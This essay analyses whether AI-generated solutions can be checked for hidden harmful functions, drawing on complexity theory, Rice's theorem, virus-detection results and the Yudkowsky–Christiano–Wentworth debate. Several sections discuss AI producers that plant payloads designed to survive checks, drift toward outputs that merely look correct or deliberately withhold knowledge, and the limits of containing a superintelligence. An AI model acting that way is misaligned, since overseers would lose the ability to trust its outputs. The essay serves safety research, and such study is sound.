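# Checking AI solutions for hidden functions: the limits of verification and the comparison with zero-day exploits

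## The argument and what it claims

People now use artificial intelligence to produce things they would have struggled to produce themselves, such as drug molecules, chip layouts, large programs and mathematical proofs. Someone has to decide whether each result is safe before it is used. Tests can show that a drug improves breathing or that a program returns the right answers, but it is much harder to show that the drug or program does nothing else. According to one argument in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, people may be unable to show this for the most advanced results. They would be in a similar position to antivirus software facing a zero-day exploit, an attack through a flaw still unknown to anyone who could fix it.

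Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a useful case because its developers used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. The disease scars the lungs, and untreated patients live for a median of two to three years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how software from Insilico Medicine ranked a protein called TNIK first among possible targets. A second program generated molecules that might block TNIK. Chemists made and tested the promising ones, reworked early versions that were unsuitable as medicines, and had a candidate drug about 18 months after the target was chosen.

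The drug seems to work. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 54 patients the drug and 17 a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo. The groups were small, so the margins of error are wide (10.9 to 185.9 ml for the highest dose). In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in a phase 3 trial.

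The drug's effects on proteins other than TNIK have been tested only in part. TNIK is a kinase, an enzyme that switches other proteins on or off, and drugs that block one kinase often block its relatives. Ren and colleagues tried the molecule on 430 kinases and measured its strength against the 42 it affected most. It inhibited TNIK most strongly, halving its activity at a concentration of 31 nanomolar, but it also inhibited several others at concentrations below 1,000 nanomolar. The team considered this an advantage because most of those kinases also play a part in fibrosis. For the body's thousands of other proteins, the evidence is less detailed and comes from toxicology studies, short trials in healthy volunteers, and results in patients. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons patients stopped treatment. A harm that affects one person in a hundred would, more likely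 than not, have affected none of the 54 patients. The drug may also have unexpected benefits. *Insilico's AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients*, a newsletter item from The Rundown AI, reports a possible effect on ageing, which was not one of the trial's planned outcomes.

Every new drug reaches patients with most of its effects unexamined, whether or not AI helped design it. Rentosertib is a mild case because chemists had made TNIK blockers before and have a good idea of how this one fits its target. The argument concerns AI solutions for which people lack that kind of understanding.

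### Terms

A *solution* is anything the AI hands over, such as a molecule, design, program, plan or proof. The *producer* makes the solution, and the *checker*, which may be a person, a program or another AI, decides whether to accept it. A *specification* states exactly what the solution must and must not do, and *verification* means establishing that the solution meets a stated requirement. A *hidden function* is something the solution does that its users did not ask for and have not noticed. Rentosertib's effect on the liver would have counted as a hidden function until somebody noticed it, and it is now a known side effect. A *hidden payload* is a hidden function that someone put there on purpose.

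A checker can pass a bad solution (*false acceptance*) or reject a good one (*false rejection*). A checker that rejects everything never commits a false acceptance, so neither error rate means much without the other. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on knowledge discovery with AI, shows how much the rates vary by subject. When a program such as Lean checks a formal proof line by line, the false acceptance rate is effectively zero for the theorem as written. Laboratory tests and simulations of new molecules produce both errors. Sometimes no check is feasible, because the experiment would take years or need instruments that nobody has built.

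### The argument in steps

1. The most valuable solutions an AI can supply are ones that people could not have found.
2. People cannot vouch for such a solution from their own understanding, so they can trust it only by checking it.
3. The check must show that the solution does its job and also that it does nothing else harmful.
4. No known method finds every unwanted function in a complex object.
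5. So people who use such a solution cannot rule out that it has a harmful hidden function.

The opening premise leaves out much of what people use AI for. If an AI writes in an hour a program that would have taken an engineer a week, the engineer saves time and can still read the program. The argument applies only to the uses that the premise covers, and how much of AI's value comes from those uses is an open question.

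Step 2 omits the possibility that someone who could not have found a solution may still understand it when shown it. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that overseeing an AI takes less skill than doing the work only where a bounded check exists, meaning a procedure of limited length that settles the matter. Otherwise the overseer needs full competence. The paper places the tasks for which AI is most useful, including research-level argument, in the group without such a check. That is too sweeping, since a research-level proof in Lean has one, but it fits modelling and design work well. Step 2 also omits the possibility of trusting the producer. People swallow pills whose chemistry they could not follow because they trust the manufacturer and the regulator. Trusting an AI in this way would require good evidence about its reliability and aims, and those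 who press the argument usually doubt that such evidence is available.

In step 3, checking that a solution does nothing else harmful is much harder than checking that it does its job. Let $D$ be the circumstances in which people intend to use a solution, and $X$ all the circumstances it might ever meet. The claim that it does its job covers every case in $D$, and people can list or sample those. The claim that it does nothing else harmful covers every case in $X$, including cases nobody has thought of, and needs a definition of harm that nobody has written out in full. People can't always check directly even that a solution does its job. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), which describes test environments for AI scientists, gives the example of redesigned virus shells for gene therapy. The shell should be easy to manufacture, escape the immune system and enter the right human tissue. Nobody can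 observe all that on a computer, so the check uses a stand-in, such as how well the shell packages its genetic cargo.

As worded, step 4 is hard to dispute for anything as complicated as a drug in a body. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that tools extend the limit of what people can verify without removing it, and that they introduce new failures because someone has to operate the tool correctly, interpret its output and trust its workings. Formal verification gives stronger guarantees, but only that a solution meets its specification, which may itself be wrong.

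Even if all of this is true, the argument shows only that a harmful hidden function in an AI solution cannot be ruled out. Medicine and engineering normally involve the same kind of uncertainty, and people still cross bridges every day. Concluding that the solution should not be used requires a further premise about how likely a harmful hidden function is and how bad it would be. Most of the disagreement is over that premise.

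### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky states the most extreme form of the premise in "AGI Ruin" (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. The essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), built with anything like current methods, will kill everyone. Items 28 to 30 deal with checking.

Item 28 is about the gap in ability between people and an AI that is smarter than them in some domain. The AI will consider options that never occur to them, and they cannot trace in their heads everything its outputs would lead to. Item 29 is about the environment an output must pass through before it has its real effects. That environment is enormous and people only partly understand it, so they cannot tell from looking at the output whether the effects will be good. This would also be true of a human inventor's outputs.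 The engineers who built early air conditioners understood their machines, but chemists did not work out until the 1970s that common refrigerants, the CFCs, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere.

Item 30 applies this to what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, which is something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Any such act that people cannot already carry out must draw on facts the AI has worked out and they have not, so they cannot predict all its results from their own knowledge. He concludes that no pivotal output is "humanly checkable", meaning that people could not make it safe by checking it first. The claim does not cover a lung drug or most things an AI company might sell, though it is often repeated as if it covered every output powerful enough to matter.

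In support, Yudkowsky adds that an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than people in that domain. This is a very high standard, because a checker rarely needs to foresee all the effects of a solution. It needs to establish the ones that matter, and for some solutions a short test does that. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that there is no such test for acts in the physical world. An example from item 36, which is about human minds, helps to show why. Someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct drawing of an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know. They could feel the cold air from a working machine and confirm that it did its job, but they would not know what else it did.

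Yudkowsky says in the essay's preamble that he is not claiming impossibility, although the flat wording of item 30 sounds as if he is. He thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He denies that they are on course to manage it in time and "on the first critical try", when failure would leave nobody to try again. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which lays out the wider case premise by premise, also interprets the list as saying that the task looks too hard under time pressure, not that it is impossible. It adds that keeping people in the loop is not a check in itself, since someone can pass along an AI's messages or do its physical work without understanding what the steps would achieve together.

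### Impossible, unaffordable, or not done

"We cannot check it" can mean that no checker could ever succeed. Computer science has theorems of roughly this form. For example, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that if an AI system never wrongly classifies a program as well-behaved or badly behaved, and people trust it to be that accurate, then it must decline to classify some programs that people can provably classify. Results like this concern a single method that must handle every possible program. They do not show that any particular program is uncheckable, let alone any particular drug.

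It can also mean that an adequate check exists, or could exist, but takes more time, money or skill than anyone has. Yudkowsky's claim is of this kind, because he allows that a century of retries would change the answer, and much of his claim depends on not having those retries. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, says in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* that the victim of an ordinary hack gets a new password and moves on, while an existential failure allows no second chance. A claim about limited resources can go out of date, though, because better tools may make the check easy by next year. The time, money and skill people will commit also depend on the stakes, and drug developers already spend years on trials.

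It can also mean that people could check but do not bother. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) describes developers who accept AI-written code and AI-written tests without looking closely at either, so that flawed code passes a flawed test. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) notes that generated code may run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm. A competent reader could often catch this by comparing the code with the intended method. The remedy is care and staff time, and evidence of such neglect does not show that checking is unaffordable, let alone impossible.

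### Accident and intent

None of the numbered steps depends on the producer having bad intentions. Nobody intended rentosertib's liver toxicity or the harm from CFCs. Items 28 and 29 of Yudkowsky's list also hold for a well-meaning AI. Items 30 and 31 do involve intent. In item 30 he compares the AI to an equally smart human who is "trying to fool you", and item 31 is about AIs that choose their visible outputs to deceive.

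Intent matters a great deal for how much a passed check is worth. Suppose a share $p$ of solutions have a harmful hidden function, the checker passes a bad solution with probability $\delta$, and it passes a good one with probability $r$. The share of accepted solutions that are bad is then

$$\frac{p\,\delta}{p\,\delta + (1-p)\,r}.$$

With $p$ at 1%, $\delta$ at 10% and $r$ at 90%, checking cuts the share of bad solutions from one in 100 to about one in 900 among those that pass. This reasoning is sensible for accidents, because past cases give some idea of both $p$ and $\delta$. For a hidden payload, the same numbers may be useless. If a capable producer knows the check and wants the payload to survive it, its bad solutions will not fail at the same rate as accidental ones. If bad solutions pass as often as good ones, then $\delta$ equals $r$ and the formula reduces to $p$, so checking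 does not lower the share of bad solutions at all.

The distinction between the two is not always clear. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), a report on AI agents that design algorithms and write proofs for them, warns that when an AI's proof-like argument contains an error, people often cannot tell whether it came from an honest mistake, shallow imitation of reasoning, or "optimization toward appearing correct". Such optimization requires no intention to deceive. If training rewards a system for passing a check, the system will drift towards whatever passes, including wrong answers that the check misses. Nobody intends these errors, but they cluster where the checker is weakest, so an error rate measured on ordinary mistakes will understate them.

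## When checking is easier than producing, and when it is not

A common reply to the argument is that checking work is usually much easier than doing it. For example, suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both larger than 1, whose product is 8,051. If they know no faster method, they can divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, divides it exactly 97 times. Someone who already has the answer can check it by multiplying 83 by 97.

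Adding two digits to a number makes the search for its factors by division about ten times as long, but barely slows the multiplication that checks them. Faster search methods exist, but no publicly known one lets today's computers factor the 600-digit numbers behind RSA, a widely used encryption system.

Nobody has proved that factoring has to be slow. Even 8,051 can be factored with a shortcut, because it equals 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that US security agencies said in December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption systems, though without an "immediate and widespread threat". No AI company has publicly announced a way to break RSA, according to *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026). A fast factoring method would be a problem for banks, but it would not make the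 answers any harder to check. It would narrow the gap between finding factors and checking them only by making them easier to find.

### Questions with short evidence

Factoring belongs to a large family of problems that computer scientists call NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every yes-answer has short evidence that a program can check quickly. More exactly, there must be a checking program $V$ and a length limit $p$ such that, for every input $x$,

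$$\text{the answer for } x \text{ is yes} \iff \text{some } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ makes } V(x,w) \text{ accept}.$$

Here $w$ is the evidence and $|x|$ is the length of $x$. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $|x|$, such as its square or cube. The limit $p$ grows in the same way. For the question "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?", the evidence is 83, which $V$ checks with one division.

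If the true answer is no, $V$ must reject every $w$. This makes NP problems unusually safe to delegate. A deceptive producer can do no more damage than a careless one, so people can take answers from a source they do not trust.

The definition of NP does not require any evidence for a no-answer. Showing that 8,051 has no factor between 2 and 80 takes more than one number, but the primes 83 and 97 are enough, because their product is 8,051 and a number has only one set of prime factors. For many other problems in NP, nobody knows of any short evidence for a no-answer.

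P is the class of questions that a program can answer quickly without any evidence. Every question in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the evidence and work out the answer. Whether P and NP are the same class is an open problem. Intuitively, P = NP means that "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable" (*Respect the P v NP Problem*, 2026, on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity). Most computer scientists think this is false, according to Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026).

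Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a proof that Anthropic released in November 2026 about an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem. The proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a sum of products of entries in an $n$-by-$n$ table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of $n$. The result is what most people expected, but it leaves P versus NP itself open.

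AI is making many answers easier to find, which leaves people with more answers to check. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that he is running out of practical problems, apart from breaking codes, for which anyone would still need P = NP.

### "It does X" and "it does nothing else"

Basu and Sabin use Sudoku to explain NP, but it also shows the limits of easy checking. Filling in the grid can take an hour, while checking a full grid takes seconds. The puzzle's setter also has to check that it has exactly one solution, as a proper Sudoku must. A correctly filled grid proves that there is at least one. To show that there is no other, the setter has to rule out every other way of filling the grid, which takes another search.

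Hidden functions raise the same difficulty. Write $f(x)$ for what a solution does in circumstance $x$, and $H$ for the set of harmful results. The solution has a harmful function if

$$\text{there is some } x \text{ with } f(x) \in H,$$

and one such $x$ settles the matter. It has none if

$$\text{for every } x,\ f(x) \notin H.$$

No single example can establish that an AI solution has no hidden functions. Similarly, one demonstration can show that a program is able to sort a list of names, but not that it sorts every list correctly.

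Sometimes people can check a solution by trying every case. A program whose only input is a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer that tests a billion a second can test them all in under five seconds. With a 64-bit input, the same test takes about 585 years. Ordinary programs read whole files, and people who take a drug differ in more ways than anyone can list, so testers can't try every case.

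An argument can also cover every case at once. No even number above 2 is prime, because all of them are divisible by 2, so nobody needs to test them one by one. Arguments like this depend on structure that people can reason about. A bridge designed by standard rules has plenty of it. The solutions that worry people most work for reasons nobody understands, and they may have very little structure that people can use.

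### Christiano and Wentworth

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky's list in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (2022). He thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong, and much too confident, in saying that people could not check an AI's most powerful proposals. Christiano wrote that in practical research and development, checking a solution is far easier than producing one in almost every field.

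He gave a reader several examples. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important idea without being able to come up with it. Physicists can confirm that quantum mechanics explains their observations much more easily than they could have invented it. A buyer who can run experiments on a graphics chip can tell whether it is good without knowing how to build one. He thought a buyer could judge software in the same way, as long as they can try the program, get clear explanations and have the programmers write good tests.

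These examples are convincing about whether something does its job, but much less so about whether it does anything else. Experiments can show that a chip is fast and accurate, but a chip with a harmful extra function could be both. The software example also relies on programmers explaining their work honestly. Christiano did consider deception. He thought that someone could build hardware that only seemed useful, but that this would be harder than building useful hardware, and that recognising an argument that exposed it would be easier than designing it. His argument doesn't cover hardware that is useful and also does something harmful.

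John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2024 that he and Christiano have different expectations about AI mostly because they disagree about how easy checking is. He had already objected to the way people appeal to NP. By definition, NP contains only problems whose yes-answers are easy to check, so we cannot infer from it how many real problems are easy to check.

Choosing a refrigerator is one of his examples. He cannot write down a formal test for which refrigerator would serve him best by his long-term values, so he could not check a proof that a particular one does. A commenter pointed out that complexity theory studies a different difficulty. Counting all the solutions of a logical formula is a well-defined problem that may take an enormous amount of computing. More computing power would help with that, but the shopper first needs a formal definition of the best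 refrigerator.

Wentworth also thinks most things in his house have flaws he would pay to remove if he knew about them. Someone can spend months at a desk and screen that hold their neck at a bad angle before they connect the soreness with the furniture. Buyers do not notice such flaws in the shop, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

Several people objected that Wentworth had answered the claim that checking is *easy*, when the claim was that it is *easier than producing*. They argued that noticing a chair is uncomfortable is still easier than making a better one, even if neither is easy. They are right about furniture, but for hidden functions the relative claim is little reassurance. If designing a drug would take people a thousand years and checking it fully would take a hundred, checking would be ten times easier but still take too long to be practical.

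Wentworth accepts that many properties are easy to check. But he argues that if people's survival depends on even one property of an AI system that they cannot check, being able to check all the others does not make the system safe to rely on.

### The halting problem

Wentworth's formal counterexample uses programs that halt, meaning they eventually finish. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will halt on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve this problem in every case.

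Suppose such a program, $H$, existed. We could use it to write another program, $D$, which takes the text of any program and runs $H$ to check whether that program would halt when run on its own text. $D$ then loops forever if $H$ outputs yes and halts if $H$ outputs no. So when $D$ runs on its own text, it loops if $H$ outputs that it will halt, and halts if $H$ outputs that it won't. $H$ is wrong either way, so an $H$ that is always right cannot exist. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, and Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly every question about what programs compute.

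Even very short programs can be hard to analyze. A few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers where $a^n + b^n = c^n$ and $n$ is greater than 2, and stop if any are found. Nobody knew whether that program would ever stop until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it. Running a program for long enough will confirm that it halts if it does, but no amount of waiting can show that it never will.

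It is easy to write a program that halts, such as "print 1, then stop", but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Wentworth concludes that producing a solution can be easier than checking one.

The comparison is uneven because the producer supplies only one program of their choice, while the checker has to handle every possible program. How hard a solution is to check also depends partly on what comes with it. A producer who knows that a program halts usually has a reason for thinking so, and could give that reason to the checker. The factoring example works the same way in reverse. It is easy to make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying 83 and 97. A checker who receives only the product, 8,051, has to search for the factors, but one who also receives 83 and 97 has almost nothing to do.

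Another commenter noted that checking a solution never has to take more work than producing it if the checker can use the producer's method, because the checker can just solve the problem again. This does not help people checking an AI whose methods they cannot follow.

### Refusing what one cannot understand

Several commenters answered the halting example by saying that a buyer does not have to judge arbitrary objects. Someone who asks for a program that halts can reject one they cannot follow and ask for a clearer one. For instance, any program without loops or calls to itself will halt, and a reader can easily see that.

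For halting, this rule excludes few useful programs, because programmers can limit the number of steps in almost any of them and so guarantee that it stops. Websites do something similar when they let visitors format comments in a small language that allows bold text, links and little else. They don't accept arbitrary web code because it is hard to establish that such code is harmless. This works because the site's owner knows in advance what visitors need. Chemists have no comparable set of rules that allows only molecules that are safe to swallow.

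The rule's downside depends on how many useful solutions it would reject. Most programs that an engineer could also have written would pass. Rentosertib, the lung drug, and most existing medicines would fail a strict version, because nobody can trace everything they do in the body.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 major mathematical results that its AI had found. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years but found this one impossible to read without help from an AI.

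Under a strict rule, mathematicians would have had to refuse nearly all 372 results that day. A looser rule would allow them to accept a solution that nobody understands if it comes with evidence people can check. The Unique Games proof and some of the others came with code for Lean, the proof-checking program, so they would pass if the code states the intended theorem, which is not certain. Aaronson was only "pretty sure" of the Unique Games proof, and Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warned that someone may mistranslate a theorem into Lean, so that Lean verifies a different one.

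Sending a solution back to be rewritten can also work. Gasarch mentions that Fortnow asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. He expects that people will read, understand and, where necessary, repair the new proofs, but that this will take time. The rule's main drawback in mathematics is therefore delay, which is harmless for a theorem but more serious when the solution is a treatment for a fatal disease.

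It is hard to say what share of useful solutions the rule would allow. It would allow those that people could nearly have produced themselves and those that are easy to understand once found. It would exclude most of the solutions that the argument is about, unless they came with separate evidence. As a defence of checking, the rule therefore works mainly by giving up many of the benefits people wanted from AI.

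The rule also assumes that people know when they have failed to understand something. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. Kempe's mistake was honest, but a producer who wanted to deceive checkers would look for mistakes that leave them believing they have understood the work.

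Once someone had found the flaw in Kempe's proof, other mathematicians could confirm it. A commenter argued that software security is similar, since it is very hard to tell whether a large program has a vulnerability but usually easy to confirm one that somebody points out, and AI systems could point them out. Others replied that people could keep confirming and fixing such flaws without ever showing that none were left.

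The commenter also asked for an example of a vulnerability that people could not recognise even after somebody had explained it. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any proves little. This is partly right, but some of those vulnerabilities would later cause visible failures, which would give investigators a reason to revisit the explanations they had dismissed. If that never happened over many years, it would be some evidence that such cases are rare.

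### Carlsmith's division of research

The difficulty of checking also varies by field. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether people could safely hand AIs the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, known as alignment research. He asks what people can use to judge a piece of research.

Research is easiest to judge when it aims to improve a single number, such as how well a model predicts text. Most science needs more interpretation, but physicists and biologists keep finding wrong ideas through experiments. Mathematicians rely on formal methods instead, and Carlsmith notes that people judged proofs fairly well even without computers. Research tends to be harder to judge in fields where these checks are less available. For example, neuroscientists can do only limited experiments on brains, and economists often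 cannot run controlled experiments.

He uses "conceptual research" to mean work that neither experiments nor formal methods can check at the time someone has to judge it. Examples include philosophy, predictions about the distant future, and some political debates. People can think and argue about such work, but they do not then get to see the answer, and their disagreements tend to last. The category depends only on which checks are available, so Einstein's theory of relativity, though a great conceptual advance, does not count because mathematics and observation could test it.

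A solution can be easy to check in one respect and hard to check in another. A 12-week trial can measure a drug's effect on breathing over 12 weeks, but nobody knows its effect over 30 years when the first patients have to decide whether to take it. A plan for reforming an economy is even harder to check, because there is no identical country to use as a control.

When people cannot judge the work itself, they can look at how it was produced. Someone who cannot follow a textbook on string theory can still consider the authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed the book. Carlsmith notes that people often combine both kinds of evidence. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect is not clever enough to have invented it. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi should persuade the detective much less.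 So a plausible explanation from an AI becomes weaker evidence as the AI becomes more capable, unless people have some other reason to trust it.

In the discussion of the essay, a critic argued that the division was a distraction and that only the difference between easy and hard checking mattered. Carlsmith agreed that this difference was what ultimately mattered, but he wanted to know what makes checking easy, and he thought that experiments and formal methods were among the most important factors.

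Another commenter raised a more serious objection, about omissions. A researcher can usually confirm an AI's claim that a paper lacks a particular important idea, but has no comparable way to check a claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that people face the same problem in every field where they want an AI's best suggestions, so there will be strong commercial reasons to work on it. But he thought the problem would be much harder with AIs that deliberately withhold what they know.

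## What the impossibility theorems prove

The halting problem is the question of whether a program ever finishes. Checking for hidden functions means answering many other questions, such as whether a program ever leaks a password. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that nearly all questions about what programs do are undecidable too. Other researchers have proved similar results about computer viruses and advanced AI. These theorems are sound, but they don't support the broader conclusion, drawn by some of these researchers, that nobody can ever verify that a powerful AI is safe.

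### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem proves that no checker can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A behavioural property concerns what the program does, such as "it outputs the square of any number it receives". The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as "it contains a loop", which a reader can check by looking. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some do not.

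The proof shows that such a checker would solve the halting problem. With squaring as the property, it goes like this:

1. Suppose a program $C$ can determine, for every program, whether it squares numbers correctly.
2. Pick any program $A$ and any input $i$. We want to know whether $A$ halts on $i$.
3. Write a new program, $T$. When $T$ receives a number $n$, it first runs $A$ on $i$ and ignores the result. If that run ever finishes, $T$ outputs $n^2$.
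4. If $A$ halts on $i$, then $T$ squares every number. If $A$ does not halt, $T$ never outputs anything, so it does not square numbers.
5. Give the text of $T$ to $C$. Its output is "yes" exactly when $A$ halts on $i$, so $C$ would solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, $C$ cannot exist.

Nobody has to run $T$, so it doesn't matter that $T$ might run forever. For other properties, only the last stage of $T$ has to change. For harmlessness, $T$ runs $A$ in isolation and then does something harmful, so $T$ is harmless exactly when $A$ never halts.

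A checker that always gives an answer must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it made only a finite number of mistakes, a programmer could correct them all by adding a list of exceptions, and the result would be a perfect checker, which is impossible.

Violations of a rule are sometimes easier to confirm than compliance. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide which ones may run. One rule forbids a certain operation. Running a program for long enough will reveal any violation, just as it will reveal that a program halts if it does, but no amount of running can show that a violation will never happen. A rule that every request must eventually get an answer is harder to check. If one request has waited a year, the answer may still come, and if a thousand requests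 have been answered, the next may not be. Pérez-Acle proves that no method can confirm every case of compliance with this rule, and that no method can confirm every violation.

Pérez-Acle gives an example like the program that searches for exceptions to Fermat's Last Theorem, but based on a problem that was still open. The program checks each even number above 2 and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below $4 \times 10^{18}$, but when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, nobody had proved the conjecture, so nobody could certify this very short program as safe.

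### Cohen's virus result

Fred Cohen studied computer viruses in the early 1980s. His *Computer Viruses* (1987) counts a program as a virus if it can insert copies of itself into other programs, even if the copies differ from the original. His earlier *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) argues that no program can identify all viruses without error.

His argument resembles Turing's. Suppose a perfect detector, $D$, existed. Someone could then write a program that runs $D$ on its own text and infects other programs only if $D$ classifies it as clean. If $D$ classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so $D$ is wrong. If $D$ classifies it as clean, it infects other programs, so $D$ is wrong in that case too.

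In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, the computer scientist David Evans uses the method of Rice's proof to reach the same result without that program, which may look like a trick that has little to do with real viruses. He takes any program and adds an instruction at the end that infects a file. If the original program halts, the combined program reaches that instruction and acts as a virus. The original program might infect files before it gets to the end, so Evans redirects everything it writes to temporary copies of the files and deletes them afterwards.

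Neither proof depends on viruses being harmful. Cohen described a virus that would ask the user's permission and compress program files to less than half their size. A compiler that produces a new version of itself is also a virus by his definition. A detector for *harmful* viruses would also need a definition of harm, and Evans points out that people disagree about this. A program that replaces the advertisements on web pages could be malware or an ad blocker that the computer's owner installed.

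Cohen thought imperfect detection could still be useful. He wrote that every detection scheme will miss some virus, although any particular virus can be detected by some scheme. He suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses in return for catching many others.

### What a checker can still do

These proofs rule out only a checker that always answers and is never wrong. For hidden functions, wrongly accepting a solution is usually more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, so a checker can reject any solution it cannot show to be safe, although it will then reject some safe ones.

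A checker can also be perfect for a restricted class of programs. Pérez-Acle describes what such a checker needs. Let $P$ be all the programs that are safe to run, and $O$ the safe programs that people actually need to run. The checker can work from any list $A$ with

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P,$$

as long as a program can determine what is on the list. Every program people need is then on it, and no unsafe program is. It doesn't matter that the list leaves out other safe programs. The verifier for eBPF, a system that runs small programs inside the core of the Linux operating system, works roughly in this way. It admits only programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

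A cruder checker rejects more harmless programs. Pérez-Acle tested a very crude one on simple machines with only a few states. It accepted a machine only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. It accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Better methods settled whether a program was safe or unsafe for 98.2% of the 483,641 valid programs with up to four instructions, and made no mistakes. Programs that do useful work are much longer, so these figures are little help in estimating what share of them a strict checker would accept.

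Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs to see how often the theoretical difficulty arises by chance. About 1.6% performed the forbidden operation. For programs with 24 instructions, running each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and 16 steps missed 2.9%. At 128 steps or more, the test missed none, regardless of program length. But for every checker that stopped before the full time limit, Pérez-Acle could construct a program that it judged wrongly. Random programs are a poor model of real software, but these results fit the idea that unsafe behavior is easier to detect when it arises by accident than when someone hides it deliberately.

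The theorems also assume unlimited time and memory, which real computers don't have. If the rule is only that a program must not perform the forbidden operation within an hour, a checker can test this by running the program for an hour in a sealed environment. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that always gets this right must take nearly the whole hour on some programs.

The halting problem is also decidable for computers with finite memory. A computer without outside input that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever, so a checker could simulate it until it either halts or repeats. This is impractical because even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has $2^{131{,}072}$ possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. (Evans, who uses this example, gives 81 digits, which is far too few, but even that is more than enough for his point.) For real machines, the barrier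 is therefore the amount of computation that checking requires, which depends heavily on the program being checked.

### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) models a superintelligence as a program $R$ that takes the state of the world, $D$, as input and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that $R(D)$ will harm humans, and otherwise lets it act. Any such strategy has to decide whether $R(D)$ will harm humans, which the paper calls the harming problem.

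The harming problem is undecidable, and the proof resembles that of Rice's theorem. For any program and input, we can build a new program that runs the original on that input in isolation and then harms people. The new program is harmful exactly when the original halts on that input, so a method that could judge every $R$ and $D$ would solve the halting problem.

By itself, this shows only that no method works for every machine, but people would want to contain one particular machine. To cover that case, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program, that the state of the world can include any program for it to run, and that at least one of its available operations harms humans. Predicting what this machine will do in every possible world then means predicting what every program will do.

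Most of the paper's conclusion rests on that assumption, which is open to question. An ordinary laptop can also run any program, up to the limits of its memory, and its owner can still run untrusted software in isolation. A machine that can carry out every possible calculation will still never perform an operation that its designers left out. A defender of the paper would presumably reply that a superintelligence is useful only if it can act on the world, where almost any action could do harm. That is plausible, but it is a claim about usefulness, not a theorem. It also makes the harming problem harder to state, because the proof assumes that a program could in principle recognise harm.

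Alfonseca and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their title. They note that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety, and are confident for practical purposes that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, though nobody can prove it. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory cannot settle this. They also say that people would have to live with a small but positive error rate. The theorem does not set a minimum rate, which would depend on the machines people build.

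### Checkers that may abstain

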